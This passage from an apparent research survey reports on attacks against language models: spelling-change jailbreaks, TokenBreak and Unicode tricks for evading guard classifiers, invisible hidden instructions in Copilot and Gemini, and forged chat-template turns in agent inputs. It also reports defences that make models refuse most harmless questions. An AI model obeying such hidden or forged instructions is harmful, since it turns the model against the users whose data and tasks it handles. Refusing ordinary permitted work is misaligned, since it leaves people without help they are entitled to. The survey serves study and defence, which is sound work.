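If the missing examples cause the vulnerability, adding them should fix it. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned the five models on a mix of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They rewrote half of the harmful requests using the same kinds of spelling changes as the attack.

They compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, making the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer. The table gives the results for the largest standard training set. Attack success is the share of 200 harmful requests for which up to 200 random spelling changes produced an at least partly harmful answer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refused, out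 of 250 from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Attack success: before | After DPO | After SFT | Over-refusal: before | After DPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
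| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |

(Llama's 37% before training is far below the 89% that Zhang and colleagues measured with fewer attempts. The studies used different judges, and Li, Wu and Liu had the model always choose its most probable word, which removes one source of lucky successes.)

DPO did not change over-refusal, but it did not protect models reliably. Its best result was on Mistral, where attack success fell from 35% to 28%. When Li, Wu and Liu repeated that training four times on a smaller set, changing only the random starting conditions, attack success was 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%. More training data did not help Llama or Qwen-2.5.

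SFT protected Llama and Gemma well, but both then refused two thirds of the harmless questions. A model can achieve a low attack success rate just by refusing nearly everything that looks suspicious. To distinguish this from a real repair, Li, Wu and Liu ran their space-adding search on harmful requests and on harmless ones that the model wrongly refused. If training had taught a model to recognise broken-up dangerous words, the search should fail on the harmful requests but still overturn the mistaken refusals. In Gemma, the search's success rate fell from 100% to 6% on the harmful requests and from 100% to 13% on the harmless ones, so the model had become more inclined to refuse in general. Only Qwen-3-4B showed a sign of selective repair, but the actual attack success rate against it barely changed.

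Li, Wu and Liu also trained Llama with SFT on clean requests only. Over-refusal rose to 67.6%, almost the same as after training with misspelled requests. The search's success on harmful requests dropped by 49 points, compared with 55 after training with misspelled ones. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from extra refusal training of any kind, rather than from the misspelled examples. Li, Wu and Liu interpret their results as showing that examples of broken-up text are necessary for a repair but not sufficient, but this comparison makes it doubtful that they are necessary.

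The failure may also be due to the training method. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned models of at most 8 billion parameters, always using LoRA with a rank of 16, which limits how much the added weights can change the model. A larger model with all its weights trained might better distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, but they did not test this.

Small differences in the table mean little. Three language models rated the same answers from four versions of Llama, and no person checked their ratings. On one version, their estimates of attack success ranged from 24% to 42%. All three ranked the original as the easiest to attack, followed by the DPO-trained version. The SFT-trained version and one protected by a guard classifier were much harder to attack, and the rankings differed only in which of those two was safer.

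### Correcting, filtering and thinking first

Other defences leave the model's weights unchanged, such as correcting the text before the model reads it. When Li, Wu and Liu turned digits back into letters, they recovered between 60% and 100% of the lost refusals, depending on the model. Restoring normal capitals worked about as well. When words were broken up by spaces, correction recovered no refusals on four of the five models, because a simple program cannot tell which spaces belong in the text.

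A guard classifier worked best. With Llama Guard 3 checking the input, attack success fell from 37% to 10% on Llama and from 35% to 7% on Mistral, while over-refusal rose by less than one point on each. A separate classifier has weaknesses of its own, but here it raised over-refusal less than SFT did.

Reasoning before answering can also help. Qwen-3-4B has a mode in which it writes out its reasoning first, and turning this on reduced successful attacks from 11 to 3 out of 200 requests. The model often spelled the broken word correctly in its reasoning, identified the request as harmful and then refused. Without the reasoning, it sometimes treated the same word as a typo and tried to help. For models without such a mode, Li, Wu and Liu added an instruction to analyse the request first. Mistral's refusals of misspelled harmful requests rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell slightly, from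 70% to 64%.

A different form of self-checking did work on Llama. Zhang and colleagues used SAGE, a published defence that wraps each request in an instruction to judge it before answering. With 100 random spellings per request, attack success fell from 89% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, and to zero on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The wording of such instructions seems to matter a good deal, and some bring back over-refusal. In tests by Li, Wu and Liu, Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder to behave responsibly, lowered attack success on Llama to 11% but raised refusals of the harmless questions from 7.2% to 25.6%.

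## Text that a person, a filter and a model read differently

The input to an AI assistant often has three readers: a person, a guard classifier that checks it for attacks, and the main model that answers it. The person sees the stored text *x* on a screen as a picture *r*(*x*), while the classifier and the model each split the same text into tokens with their own tokeniser. An attack only needs two of these readers to read the text differently. An instruction gets through if the model recognises it but the classifier does not flag the text. If two texts contain different characters but look the same, so that *r*(*x*) = *r*(*x*′), a person can approve one without noticing that the model received the other. The attacker only has to send text, and the main model may be working as its developers intended.

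### How one extra letter can hide a word from a classifier

A guard classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and its output can depend on a few words. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) describes a way to hide those words from the classifier. The authors' program, developed at the security company HiddenLayer, finds the words that most influence the output and adds one letter to the front of each. People can still read the words easily, but the extra letter can change how the tokeniser splits them.

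One example is the misspelling "hidiot". BPE and a similar tokenisation method, WordPiece, split it into "hid" and "iot", so the classifier no longer receives the token "idiot". A third method, Unigram, splits it into "h" and "idiot", which keeps "idiot" as one token.

Schulz and colleagues explain the difference by saying that BPE and WordPiece work from left to right. That is true of WordPiece, which takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits the start of the word and then moves on to the rest. BPE can merge letters anywhere in the word, but it also never compares complete ways of splitting the word. Unigram does. It gives each token *t* a probability *p*(*t*), estimated from training text, and chooses the split with the highest value of

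the sum of log *p*(*t*) over all tokens *t* in the split.

Suppose the log probabilities are −6 for "h", −11 for "idiot", −10 for "hid" and −13 for "iot". The split "h" + "idiot" totals −17 and "hid" + "iot" totals −23. Unigram picks the higher total, so "idiot" stays one token.

The study tested nine classifiers, one for each combination of three kinds of tokeniser and three tasks, on 1,000 examples per task. It also tested a repair for BPE and WordPiece classifiers. A Unigram tokeniser first splits the text, and a small program then translates the pieces into tokens from the classifier's vocabulary, so the classifier needs no retraining.

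| Task | Tokeniser | Caught before the change | Of these, missed after it | Missed with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62.20% | 2.09% | 0.00% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 58.80% | 11.90% | 0.17% |
| Prompt injection | Unigram | 35.60% | 0.00% | – |
| Spam | BPE | 98.10% | 4.28% | 4.08% |
| Spam | WordPiece | 99.20% | 78.93% | 29.74% |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.80% | 0.00% | – |
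| Toxic comments | BPE | 78.40% | 25.26% | 18.88% |
| Toxic comments | WordPiece | 78.50% | 76.05% | 22.93% |
| Toxic comments | Unigram | 87.70% | 0.00% | – |

The attack never worked on a Unigram classifier. But there was only one classifier for each combination, and the classifiers differ in model family as well as tokeniser. The repair gives a cleaner comparison because it changes the tokens but not the classifier. It cut the WordPiece failures by more than half but hardly helped the BPE spam filter, so the tokeniser explains only part of the weakness. All the test examples were attacks, spam or abuse, so the results don't show whether the repair causes more false alarms on harmless text.

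Schulz and colleagues checked that a main model still understands the altered text by giving two altered prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. It responded to each much as it had to the original, misreading one in the same way and refusing the other. The extra letters evidently made little difference to how the model read the prompts, but neither prompt made it do anything it shouldn't.

### A Unigram classifier that loses the spaces

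Unigram tokenisers also have weaknesses. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) found that the Unigram tokeniser in Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier removes all spaces before splitting the text, so "now here" and "nowhere" become the same input. The tokeniser then has to infer word boundaries from token scores. If an attacker puts a certain harmless word before a suspicious one, the end of the first and the start of the second can form a higher-scoring token, and the suspicious word disappears from the token sequence. Most open-weight models that such a classifier would protect use BPE tokenisers that keep the spaces, so they receive the words as written.

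Chester used a tool that shows how much each token contributes to a classifier's verdict, and reworded prompts until the important tokens were gone. In one example, the classifier rated the original prompt 99% likely to be an attack and the reworded one 99% likely to be safe. Qwen 2.5 still understood a prompt altered in this way. Chester worked through a handful of examples by hand, gave no success rate, and had no reliable way to predict which altered prompts a main model would understand. Schulz and colleagues object that models often can't fully understand such prompts.

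Meta designed its Prompt Guard 2 classifier for the narrow task of detecting explicit jailbreak techniques. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on the system, says that these techniques tend to use repetitive and recognisable wording. A model with 86 million parameters can therefore detect them with little compute, but its verdict depends on recognising that wording.

### Testing guards with altered characters

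The broadest test of guards against altered characters is in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* by Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for Mindgard, a company that tests AI security. They altered each of 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks in twelve ways and sent the results to six guards. Some changes were visible, such as accents, upside-down text or digits in place of letters. Others used look-alike or zero-width characters, and two hid the whole text inside invisible characters.

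An altered prompt counts as a success for the attacker if the guard classifies it as harmless. This count includes prompts that the guard would have missed anyway, so the table also gives the share of prompts it missed before they were altered.

| Guard | Injections missed, unaltered | Injections missed, altered | Jailbreaks missed, unaltered | Jailbreaks missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 0% | 92% |
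| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 0% | 70% | 0% | 73% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 10% | 60% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 1% | 51% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | – | – |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | – | – | 13% | 73% |

The two guards that caught almost every unaltered prompt, Vijil's and Meta's, missed most of the altered ones. A guard's score on unaltered prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches altered ones.

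Protect AI's second version did far better. Most of its failures came from the two changes that hide the whole text. The averages imply that it missed at most about 9% of the injections altered in the other ten ways, compared with 16% of unaltered injections. It may have learned to treat odd characters as a warning sign. If so, it might also block harmless messages that contain them, but Hackett and colleagues tested no harmless prompts.

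They also tried eight attacks that change selected words, mostly by substituting synonyms or adding typos. Protect AI's second version missed 68% of injections altered in these ways, while Meta's guard missed only 3%. Their ranking was the reverse on altered characters. Testing a guard against only one kind of change can therefore miss its main weakness.

A prompt that gets past a guard still has to work on the main model. Hiding text in an emoji got past every guard every time, but a main model that cannot extract the hidden text will not act on it. The guards in this study protected GPT-4o mini, which almost never followed hidden instructions in a later experiment with two similar hiding methods, described below. Hackett and colleagues checked informally that altered prompts still worked, and they call for more rigorous measurement. Some guards can also handle some altered text, as Llama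 Guard 3 did with many of the misspelled requests in the previous section.

Two studies found similar weaknesses in other text classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text by replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. With 5% of characters replaced, 13% of the texts escaped detection. The share rose to 41% with 20% replaced and stayed there at higher rates. The paper suggests that the look-alikes turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. Rare tokens are more likely, because the detector is built on RoBERTa, whose byte-based tokeniser can encode any character without an unknown token. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checked whether altered characters survive delivery to a phone. Look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact over both SMS and its successor RCS, and the messages looked the same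 on Android phones and iPhones.

### Characters that people cannot see or tell apart

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. In 2021 it had 143,859 characters, including many that look alike and some that have no visible shape. Most have a legitimate purpose.

| Kind of character | Normal purpose | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes (homoglyphs) | Writing another alphabet, such as Cyrillic | Replacing letters without changing how a word looks |
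| Zero-width characters | Controlling whether neighbouring letters or emoji join | Breaking up words or carrying hidden text |
| Variation selectors | Choosing a style for the character before them | Carrying hidden text |
| Tag characters | Once marked a text's language, now form part of some flag emoji | Carrying hidden text |
| Direction controls | Mixing scripts such as Arabic and English | Showing characters in a different order from the stored one |

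A character can be invisible in one program and visible in another. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) displayed 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Only 130 had no visible effect in any of them, and the paper warns that even these might show up in other programs.

A tokeniser that works with bytes can encode every character, including those that a screen doesn't show. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) examined how tokenisers encode the 256 variation selectors, most of which take four bytes to store. Mistral 7B's tokeniser turns each byte into its own token, while Llama 3.1's usually merges two of the bytes and produces three tokens. In both cases, the model receives a distinct sequence of numbers for a character that the user cannot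 see. If the training text contained enough of these sequences, the model may have learned what they stand for.

### Bad Characters

Criminals used these characters before researchers tested them on language models. In 2018, attackers put zero-width characters into malicious links to get the links past Microsoft's Office 365. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts this attack and shows that zero-width characters could also mislead commercial language services. Two months later, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) covered a broader set of techniques, including look-alikes, invisible characters, reordering and deletion. Deletion inserts extra characters along with backspaces that remove them from the screen. *Bad Characters* is now the usual reference, and garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, has a standard test based on it.

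An instruction to send money shows account 1234 on the screen, but the stored text contains 4321 and a control character that reverses its display. A translation system given the stored text produced a French version with 4321. When one letter of "paypal" was a Cyrillic look-alike, Google Translate turned the word into the Russian for "father".

Boucher and colleagues used an automated search to place up to five hidden changes in each text. They tested eight systems, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, on translation, abuse detection and three other tasks. One change often did noticeable damage, and three made most of the systems useless. The attacker needed little information about the target. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the search produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 80.0% of cases when the attacker could see the system's probabilities,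 and in 79.6% when the attacker could see only the final answer.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, including IBM's toxic comment detector, although look-alike characters, reordering and deletion all made that detector less accurate. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenisers discarded the invisible characters or that the training text had contained them.

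The attack also worked on search engines. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, and the same phrase with 250 invisible characters in it returned none. Deleted text is harder to exploit because most programs don't copy it to the clipboard, so the attacker has to send the stored characters directly.

### How well models read through invisible characters

Many of the systems from 2021 failed because they replaced each character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, which lost information. Models with byte-based tokenisers receive every character, and some can recover the intended text even when most of the input is noise.

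Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They put invisible characters called variation selectors, chosen at random, after every visible character, so the question looked the same on the screen. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B in reasoning mode fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and to 2.2% with three. DeepSeek's reasoning model still solved 70.6% of the problems with three, down from 94.4% on clean text.

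The damage comes mostly from the added characters, not from how they split words into tokens. With reasoning off, Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the clean problems and 91.4% when each character was a separate token, but only 43.4% with an invisible character after each one. Telling the model to remove the noise first raised its score to 66.0%, and showing it an example raised the score to 78.8%. When the model rewrote a question, it produced whole words instead of copying letters one at a time. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that it had already recognised the words while processing the input.

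Visible noise was worse for the model, partly because of the tokeniser. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a capital A after every character, accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than when they inserted two. A single A often merged with its neighbours into misleading tokens. When they forced every character to be its own token, one A no longer reduced accuracy more than two.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models could often, but not always, recognise a look-alike character and restore the original. Gemini, for example, failed to identify one version of the digit 7 that people can read easily. Digits are a particular risk because the surrounding words rarely show which number the writer meant.

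### Following instructions that nobody can see

Hidden text is a more serious risk if the model can read it, because it can contain instructions. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models 30 trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. He hid the instructions in either zero-width or tag characters, and varied how much he told the model about them. He ran every test with and without a tool for running Python code. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over hiding methods and hints.

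| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the characters. But the averages exaggerate the danger from an ordinary web page or email, since most of the tests gave the model a hint, either that hidden text was present or how to read it. Without any hint, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time without the tool, and between 0% and 11% with it. The higher rates apply when an attacker can also put decoding instructions into the prompt, for instance through a plug-in's description.

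With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of instructions in zero-width characters but almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the instructions in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that differences in the tokenisers or training data explain this, but did not examine either. The models tested are all older ones. Because a wrong trivia answer is harmless, the study measures whether invisible text can steer a model, not whether the model would do something dangerous.

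### Incidents in deployed assistants

Graves reports that in 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used tag characters to put invisible prompts into Microsoft Copilot and extract users' data through links with hidden contents. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August that year, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024).

The next widely reported case involved Google's Gemini, which can read a user's email and calendar. The security company FireTail found that an attacker could send a calendar invitation with hidden text. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, describes an event whose title looks like an ordinary meeting to the user, but Gemini also receives the hidden text when it reads the event out. An attacker could use this text to change the apparent organiser or add a link. Hidden text in a product review could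 also make an assistant recommend a fraudulent shop in its summary.

FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" reply, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* reports that Google regarded it as social engineering, meaning the deception of a person, and had no plans to fix it. The user still has to believe the false details or follow the link, but people can usually protect themselves from social engineering by looking closely at a message, and here there is nothing for them to see. According to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*, FireTail's chief executive replied that removing such risks makes users safer whatever they are called, and advised organisations to consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to email and calendars.

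The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) classes the case as an incident in which harm is "realized or at least ongoing". The reason it gives is that attackers could exploit the flaw, but this shows only that harm is possible. The published accounts describe demonstrations by researchers and name no victims.

FireTail compared several assistants and ran a second test with text hidden in emoji, which it describes in *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026).

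| Assistant | Tag characters, 2025 | Text hidden in emoji, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Vulnerable on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| ChatGPT | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Claude | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Microsoft Copilot | Not vulnerable | – |
| Meta AI | – | Not vulnerable |

Claude's results in FireTail's tests differ from those in Graves's study, where Claude models were the most likely to follow hidden instructions. Graves used Anthropic's programming interface and often gave the models hints and a tool. FireTail tested finished assistants, some of which appear to strip tag characters before the text reaches the model. A company that builds its own product on the same model may lack this protection, so it should test the finished product.

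### Normalisation and its costs

The main fix is normalisation, which removes characters or maps them to standard ones before tokenisation. The guard and the main model should both receive the same normalised text. If the system normalises only the guard's copy, a hidden instruction disappears from the text the guard checks but still reaches the main model. Prompt Guard 2 has a related problem because its tokeniser removes spaces that the main model keeps.

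NFKC, one of several standard forms that Unicode defines for text, replaces characters such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. It can also change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 5² into 52. It does not replace Cyrillic look-alikes, because they are real letters of another alphabet, and it does not remove zero-width or tag characters. A developer who relies on NFKC alone is therefore still exposed to most of the attacks in this section.

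Removing all invisible characters would stop hidden text, but ordinary writing needs some of them. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep certain letters apart within a word, several Indian scripts use joiners to control the shapes of letters, and many emoji are simpler ones combined with joiners. Without the joiners, a family emoji appears as separate people. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales need tag characters. Graves therefore recommends filtering the patterns that carry hidden messages instead of whole classes of characters. Long runs of invisible characters are easy to spot because normal writing rarely needs them. A single one inside a word is harder to judge, though a filter could check whether the surrounding letters belong to a script that needs it.

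Look-alike characters are even harder to handle, because a program that changed every Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a" would damage all Russian text. The program could change only words that mix alphabets, but it might then miss words written entirely in look-alikes. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes the lists of easily confused characters that Unicode publishes. Boucher and colleagues call a complete mapping a daunting task because Unicode is so large.

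A more general defence turns the text into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software, so the model receives roughly what a person would see. In one translation test, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike characters. But the software sometimes misread clean text, which lowered the quality score of normal translations by 6.2%.

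Normalisation can also destroy evidence. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* warns that if a system normalises a message before logging it, investigators cannot recover what the attacker sent. Keeping a copy of the original solves this. No form of normalisation stops TokenBreak, because the attack adds ordinary letters.

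## Structural markers that users can imitate

Every message in a chat reaches the model with markers that show who wrote it. A user's message or a web page can contain text that looks like these markers, and some software converts that text into real markers. The model may then treat an attacker's words as if the user, the developer or the model itself had written them.

### How a chat template works

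To let a language model hold a conversation, developers use a chat template, a fixed format that joins all the messages into one sequence, and they use the same format in post-training. Most templates contain special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that mark structure instead of standing for text. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the input for a single question as

*x* = *b* + *r*₁ + *m* + *e* + *b* + *r*₂,

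where the plus sign joins token sequences. The special token *b* opens a turn and *e* closes it, *r*₁ is the word "user", *m* is the user's message and *r*₂ is the word "assistant". The input stops just after the marker for the assistant's turn, so the most likely continuation is a reply.

Longer conversations repeat the pattern *b* + *r* + *m* + *e* for each message. If a user asks an AI agent to summarise a web page, the sequence looks like this:

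| Role in the marker | What the turn contains | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System | General instructions | The developer |
| User | The request for a summary | The user |
| Assistant | A command to open the page | The model |
| Tool | The text of the page | Anyone on the internet |
| Assistant | Nothing yet | The model continues from here |

Developers train models to give the system turn more authority than the user's, and to treat a tool turn as information, never as instructions. However, a page returned by a tool and the markers around it reach the model as token numbers in the same sequence, and the model has no separate channel for identifying where each token came from.

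In principle, the markers are enough for a model to tell which role a piece of text belongs to. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the model only has to find the last special token that opened a turn and read the role after it. A two-layer network could do this.

### Three different failures

The software may turn marker-like text inside a message into real special tokens. Preventing this is called escaping, so a marker that gets converted is called unescaped. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, converted marker text in both user messages and tool results.

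If the software escapes the text, the model receives ordinary tokens that only spell out something like a marker, but it may still treat this imitation marker as the start of a new turn.

The template can also be missing or altered. The model then receives a format that was not in its post-training, even if the message is ordinary.

All three can happen by accident. According to *Separator Injection Attack* (2025), some models use readable words such as "USER" as role markers, so a document containing dialogue can confuse them about whose turn it is. A web page that explains how chat templates work could also confuse a model if the software does not escape the page's text. A developer can also easily load an open-weight model with the wrong template.

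### ChatBug

In an early account of the problem, Jiang and colleagues argued that a template is a rigid format that the model must follow but the user need not. They sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to eight models, first normally and then in two altered forms. In one, they removed the template's control tokens. In the other, they kept the template but started the assistant's turn with the first words of a compliant reply, either a fixed phrase or one that restated the request. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier, judged harmful.

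| Model | Normal request | No template | Reply begun, fixed phrase | Reply begun, restated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | – | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | – | 8.5% | 83.1% |
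| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | – | 24.2% | 11.0% |

Google's and Anthropic's interfaces always applied the template, so Jiang and colleagues could not remove it there.

An attacker can also write the start of the model's reply. This differs from the three failures above because the markers are real and in the right places. The attacker writes in a turn meant only for the model, and the model continues from what looks like its own decision to comply. This attack requires an open-weight model or an interface that lets customers start the reply.

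The results without a template look like mismatched generalisation, since the models could still carry out the request but refused it less often. But an unfamiliar format does not always break a model's refusals. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the template with another model's, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of requests, and Mistral gave fewer harmful answers than with its own template, but Vicuna and GPT-3.5 failed. Some models had evidently learned to refuse in anything that resembled a conversation, and became less reliable only when nothing marked the text as a conversation.

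Training Vicuna on examples of the attacks stopped almost all of them. Harmful answers fell from 40.4% to zero without a template, and from 89.4% to 1.9% when the reply began with the fixed phrase. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues call this a significant loss, but two defences that did not change the model's weights lowered the score by similar amounts, to 6.07 and 5.93, and stopped far fewer attacks. The test examples were of the same kinds as the training examples, so the result does not show how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

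### Forged markers on hosted services

Hosted services add their own template around the user's text, which disrupts simple attempts to forge a turn. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a jailbreak that works despite this, tested on five open-weight models offered as chatbots by Poe and HuggingChat, and on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 through their APIs. The jailbreak succeeded on 59.8% of requests on average, compared with 22.3% for plain requests and 51.6% and 43.5% for two attacks that rely on wording. The largest increase was on Llama 3.1 405B, from 13.6% to 94.1%.

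These rates cover some fairly mild requests. The attack had its clearest advantage over the others in two of the test set's 44 categories, legal advice and false advertising. One request in those categories was to draft a lease for a house.

In local tests on four open-weight models, replacing the real special tokens with random ordinary tokens lowered the average attack success rate by 33 points, to 28.6%. Special tokens could also hide a request from a guard classifier. When Zhu and colleagues used them to break up sensitive wording, the share of prompts that LlamaGuard flagged fell from 80.2% to 19.4%.

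Attackers can only forge special tokens they know. Open-weight models have public templates, but Zhu and colleagues say their attack does not work on chatbots built on proprietary models. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, they used the interface's own options to make the service arrange the turns, rather than sending special tokens themselves.

### Forged markers in what agents read

Like the invisible instructions in the previous section, a forged turn can reach an agent through a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no access to the chat. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) wrapped hidden instructions in copies of the target model's template and tested them on two collections of simulated agent tasks. Averaged over six open-weight models, plain hidden instructions succeeded 5.18% of the time on AgentDojo and 15.13% on InjecAgent. With the forged template, the rates were 32.05%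 and 45.90%. A forged conversation of several turns, in which the "user" gradually justifies the request, succeeded 52.33% of the time on InjecAgent.

Chang and colleagues did not know the templates of closed models, so they tried templates from open models. GPT-4o followed 6.4% of plain hidden instructions on AgentDojo and 40.1% of those formatted with the template of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Commercial guard software lowered the attacks' success rates, but it discarded the whole tool result whenever it raised an alarm, which often left the agent unable to finish the user's task.

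*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports more than 70 vulnerabilities across 942 commercial agents, with consequences ranging from stolen data to an attacker running code on the agent's machine.

### How much power lies in the special token itself?

A forged marker could work because the model receives a real special token or because the text looks right. Zhan and colleagues separated the two by giving models the same characters in different tokens. In one version the markers in a tool result became special tokens. In another they became ordinary tokens, as they would after escaping. That adds between 7 and 33 tokens, so a control version kept the special tokens and added the same number of tokens by splitting ordinary words. The value of the special tokens is then

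Δ = success rate of the control − success rate with ordinary tokens.

The table gives the results for 400 InjecAgent cases in which the hidden instruction calls a harmful tool.

| Model | Special tokens | Control | Ordinary tokens | No markers | Δ in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
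| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |

On three of the models, the attack worked mainly because of the special tokens. On Llama and Seed, markers written in ordinary tokens worked less well than no markers. Qwen3-8B responded mostly to the markers' text. It reasons before it acts, and when Zhan and colleagues turned the reasoning off, the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with special tokens rose slightly. Qwen apparently needed to reason to conclude from the text that a new turn had begun, but the special token had that effect immediately.

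Post-training may explain this, because these tokens appear only where a turn really begins or ends, so a model can learn to treat their embeddings as a signal that new instructions follow. In three pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version favoured the special tokens more than its base model did. Zhan and colleagues also replaced only the embedding at each marker in Llama. The attack still worked in 96.1% of cases when they used the embedding of a different special token, but in 58.4% when they used the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that make up the marker's text.

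*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* had concluded the opposite, that tag-like text matters and special tokens do not. Zhan and colleagues recount that in its test on Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They found that this probability was too close to its maximum in the chosen cases to show much change. Splitting the markers the same way lowered actual attack success on that model by 54 points.

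### When the model is fooled by ordinary text

Newer models can mistake imitation markers for real ones even when the tokeniser handles them correctly. Edelman and colleagues put fake user turns into tool results, combining imitation markers with text that sounded like a user. They compared how often models carried out AgentDojo's malicious tasks when the real user requested them and when the fake user did.

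| Model | Real user | Fake user in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

GPT-5.4, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the fake user about as often as the real one. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the fake user succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). The tools in the set-up favoured the attacker because they passed on the injected text without escaping any characters, whereas some real tools would escape them. The results show how badly the models tell speakers apart, but finished products may be safer.

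Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace the failure to writing style. They added false justifications that imitated the style of a model's private reasoning, without forged markers, to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models that had refused nearly all such requests then complied with about 60% on average. Rewriting the same justifications in another style cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%.

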